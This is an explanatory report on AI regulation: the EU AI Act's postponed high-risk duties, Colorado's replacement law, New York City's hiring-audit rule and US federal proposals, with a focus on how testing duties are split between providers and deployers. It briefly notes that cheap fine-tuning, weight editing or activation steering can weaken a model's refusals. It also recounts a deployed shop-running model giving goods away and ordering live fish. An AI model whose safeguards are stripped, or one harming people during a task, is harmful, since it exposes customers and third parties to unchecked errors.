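The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay did not cover the disclosure duty for chatbots, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In December 2026 the travel agency therefore has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but the Act does not require it to check whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

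A vendor that lawfully sells its first copy of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even when a redesign would make the product safer. They may not be able to leave it alone for long, because providers often retire the underlying models within a year or two. It therefore matters to these vendors whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change. In June 2026 the Commission was still writing guidelines on the related concept of substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

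A change to the EU's AI Act makes it easier for deployers to test for bias but does not require them to. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a deployer may need to know people's ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of that data. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this to deployers, provided that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough and that the deployer deletes the sensitive data afterwards. Some deployers may skip bias tests because they lack data they can lawfully use, and a duty to test would not have solved that problem.

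### When changing a system transfers duties

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model. Data Protection Report lists three ways this can happen: the deployer builds an agent for a high-risk purpose such as screening CVs, puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies such a system. An employer that writes a page of instructions for a general assistant to rank applicants may therefore take on all of a provider's testing duties.

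When the duties move, the company that first sold the system stops being the provider of that version, but it has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's amendments require it to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. National authorities will be able to fine companies that refuse. These requirements are the Act's clearest recognition that a business can't test properly without its supplier's cooperation.

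A supplier that doesn't want to share its system's failure modes can avoid these duties, at least on paper, by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, are stricter on the related question of when a general-purpose system itself counts as high-risk. It would count unless its provider excluded high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials pointed to such uses. If authorities treat the opt-out the same way, a provider that sets conditions for using its model in hiring or lending, as Anthropic does, would struggle to argue that it had ruled those uses out.

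If a company supplies only the model, it and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the company will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the weights openly. It is hard to see how this will work for a model such as Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download under a standard licence without contacting Alibaba.

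Fine-tuning can also make a business the provider of a new model, though few deployers will reach the threshold. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the Commission's guidelines set it at one third of the computing operations used for the original training. If a model with 100 billion parameters took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the travel agency fine-tunes that model three times over on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, it uses roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/370,000 of the threshold.

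Afdideh and colleagues report Hacker and Holweg's objection that computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Editing individual facts stored in a model's weights, or steering its internal activity, can substantially alter its behaviour with almost no computing power. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. A deployer may therefore make a model less safe without becoming responsible for documenting the new version.

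### Colorado's retreat from assessments

Colorado passed the most ambitious state law on deployers in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care, and it would have mandated annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

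The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not require any testing. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about people's access to education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it is known to fail and how to monitor it. Deployers must tell people that the technology is in use, explain unfavorable decisions and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

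Developers must also notify deployers of updates likely to affect the system's performance, including changes to model parameters and default settings. The National Eating Disorders Association says it never received such a notice about its chatbot, Tessa. But the law would probably not have covered Tessa, which gave information and didn't decide who could get treatment. It doesn't cover the travel agency's chatbot either, for the same reason. Hospitals subject to federal health-privacy law are exempt from most of the law's requirements, except when they make employment decisions.

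A general-purpose model provider may owe deployers nothing under this law. The supplier of a component doesn't count as a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the supplier's actual knowledge. This exemption is fair to a provider with thousands of customers it can't monitor, but it also gives the provider a reason not to ask what those customers are building.

If an automated decision breaks Colorado's discrimination laws, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did wrong, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 30 per cent at fault. The developer pays $30,000 and can't recover it from the deployer through an indemnity clause like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement. The developer can still raise its prices in advance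 to cover such costs, and both companies can buy insurance.

Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before acting. Penalties are up to $20,000 per violation. For the first year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would take two fifths of one employee's time.

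### An audit rule for hiring in New York City

Hiring is one of the few fields in which an American law has required users of AI to have it tested. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer has to publish a summary of the results.

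The city's rules specify whose data an audit can use. Several employers can share one audit based on their pooled records, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on other companies' records only if it has given the auditor its own. Sharing an audit cuts the cost for each employer, though a pooled result can still hide a problem at one of them.

Rules for one industry may also fail to cover the newest systems. Monitaur, which sells AI-governance software and so has an interest in the matter, reports that the SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from the model-risk rules for American banks. If that is right, a bank may have to validate a conventional credit model under those rules but not a chatbot that discusses mortgages.

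### Federal proposals and the White House audits

The three main proposals before the US Congress focus on companies that develop frontier models. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4, 2026.

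| Proposal | What sets it apart | Who would bear the duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Frontier developers |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Frontier developers |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for developers | Frontier developers |

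The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act draft would matter most to deployers. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Suppose the travel agency's AI agent cancels a stranger's booking by mistake. If the agency also stayed liable, the clause would give the stranger a second company to claim from and the model's developer a reason to prevent such errors. If the clause instead replaced the agency's liability, the agency would have less reason to test its own system. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

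The audits that AI companies have agreed to with the White House don't cover individual deployments either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might check how OpenAI tests its models, but these commitments don't require anyone to check how a hospital uses one. Deployers would benefit indirectly if the auditors published what the companies tested and what they found.

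### What providers and deployers don't know

Knowledge about an AI system is scattered among the companies that make and use it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's developer knows its limitations and known failures but not how people will use it. The organisation that uses the system understands the task best but may never hear of faults that others found earlier. Several firms may adapt the model in between, and they are often smaller and less technically able than its developer.

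Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the organisation using the system. The supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, the supplier may not know about it, or the risk may arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's, in which case there was nothing to disclose beforehand. Disclosure rules help with the first, but the other two require testing the finished system where it will be used.

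An experiment with vending machines shows how little a provider can learn about a deployment from tests on its own premises. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. The shop lost money at first, but its results improved substantially with newer models and better oversight tools. Anthropic had tested the system for months, but not on the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. When the same system went to the Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

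Still, a deployer gains a lot from knowing what its provider has already tested. Suppose the travel agency wants to check for twelve kinds of fault at $1,000 each, and the provider has checked for eight. If all eight results hold for the agency's chatbot, the agency saves $8,000. But they may not, just as a general safety filter's good scores on its developer's tests didn't carry over to finance. If only half hold, the agency saves $4,000, and it can work out which half only if the provider explains how it ran the tests as well as reporting the scores.

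Providers have reasons to disclose too little, since details of failures can help rivals and attackers. A law like Colorado's also gives them a reason to disclose too much. A developer is better protected if it warned against a use that a deployer goes ahead with, so its lawyers may list every limitation they can think of. Deployers learn little from a long list of warnings that doesn't indicate which failures are common. Letting them run their own tests, which the EU will require in some cases, makes it harder for paperwork to obscure those failures.

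### Small firms and local risks

The usual objection to duties on deployers is that they fall hardest on small firms. A $10,000 evaluation would cost 10 cents per applicant for an employer with 100,000 applicants a year and $20 per applicant for one with 500. The smaller employer may drop a useful tool or hide that it uses one. A provider could test once for everybody, and it has the engineers to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues accept this argument for some risks. For instance, stopping a model from producing prohibited content is more reliable than having every business downstream build its own filter. A weak duty on deployers alone might also lead providers to do less, as in the game that Laufer and colleagues study.

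The reply is that providers can't see local risks. OpenAI doesn't know, for example, that one employer's hiring records come almost entirely from men. And a rejected applicant loses as much at a small company as at a large one.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that software suppliers in the United States have sometimes made customers manage risks over which they had no practical control. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the system primarily responsible, but would also give its suppliers duties based on what each knows, controls and can prevent.

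Because the objection is strongest against making every deployer repeat general tests, a rule can accommodate it and still require deployers to do the work that depends on their own data, where the reply is strongest. If a provider or vendor supplied the general tests and the small employer spent $4,000 on the work specific to its own data, the employer's cost would fall from $20 to $8 per applicant. That is still a burden, but the money would pay for checks that only the employer can make.

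The EU has mostly chosen to reduce paperwork for small companies. The European Parliament and Council gave them a simplified form for technical documentation and priority access to supervised test programmes run by the AI Office, and softened the duty to train staff. They also face lower fines. For breaching most duties, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the maximum is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. A small firm's high-risk system must still provide the same level of protection, and none of these concessions makes testing cheaper.

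### Whether the rules have changed how much companies test

Nobody can yet measure how the EU's high-risk duties affect testing, because those duties haven't started to apply, and Colorado has no testing duty. Some companies may have tested more while preparing for the EU's original deadline of August 2026. Researchers could check whether companies that expected to comply by then cut their testing budgets after the EU postponed the deadline. They could also check whether businesses that build on general-purpose models test differently now that providers have to give them documentation.

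New York City has had its audit rule for longer, and the results are discouraging. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the rule. The study also has no comparison with the period before the law, so some of the 18 audits might have happened anyway.
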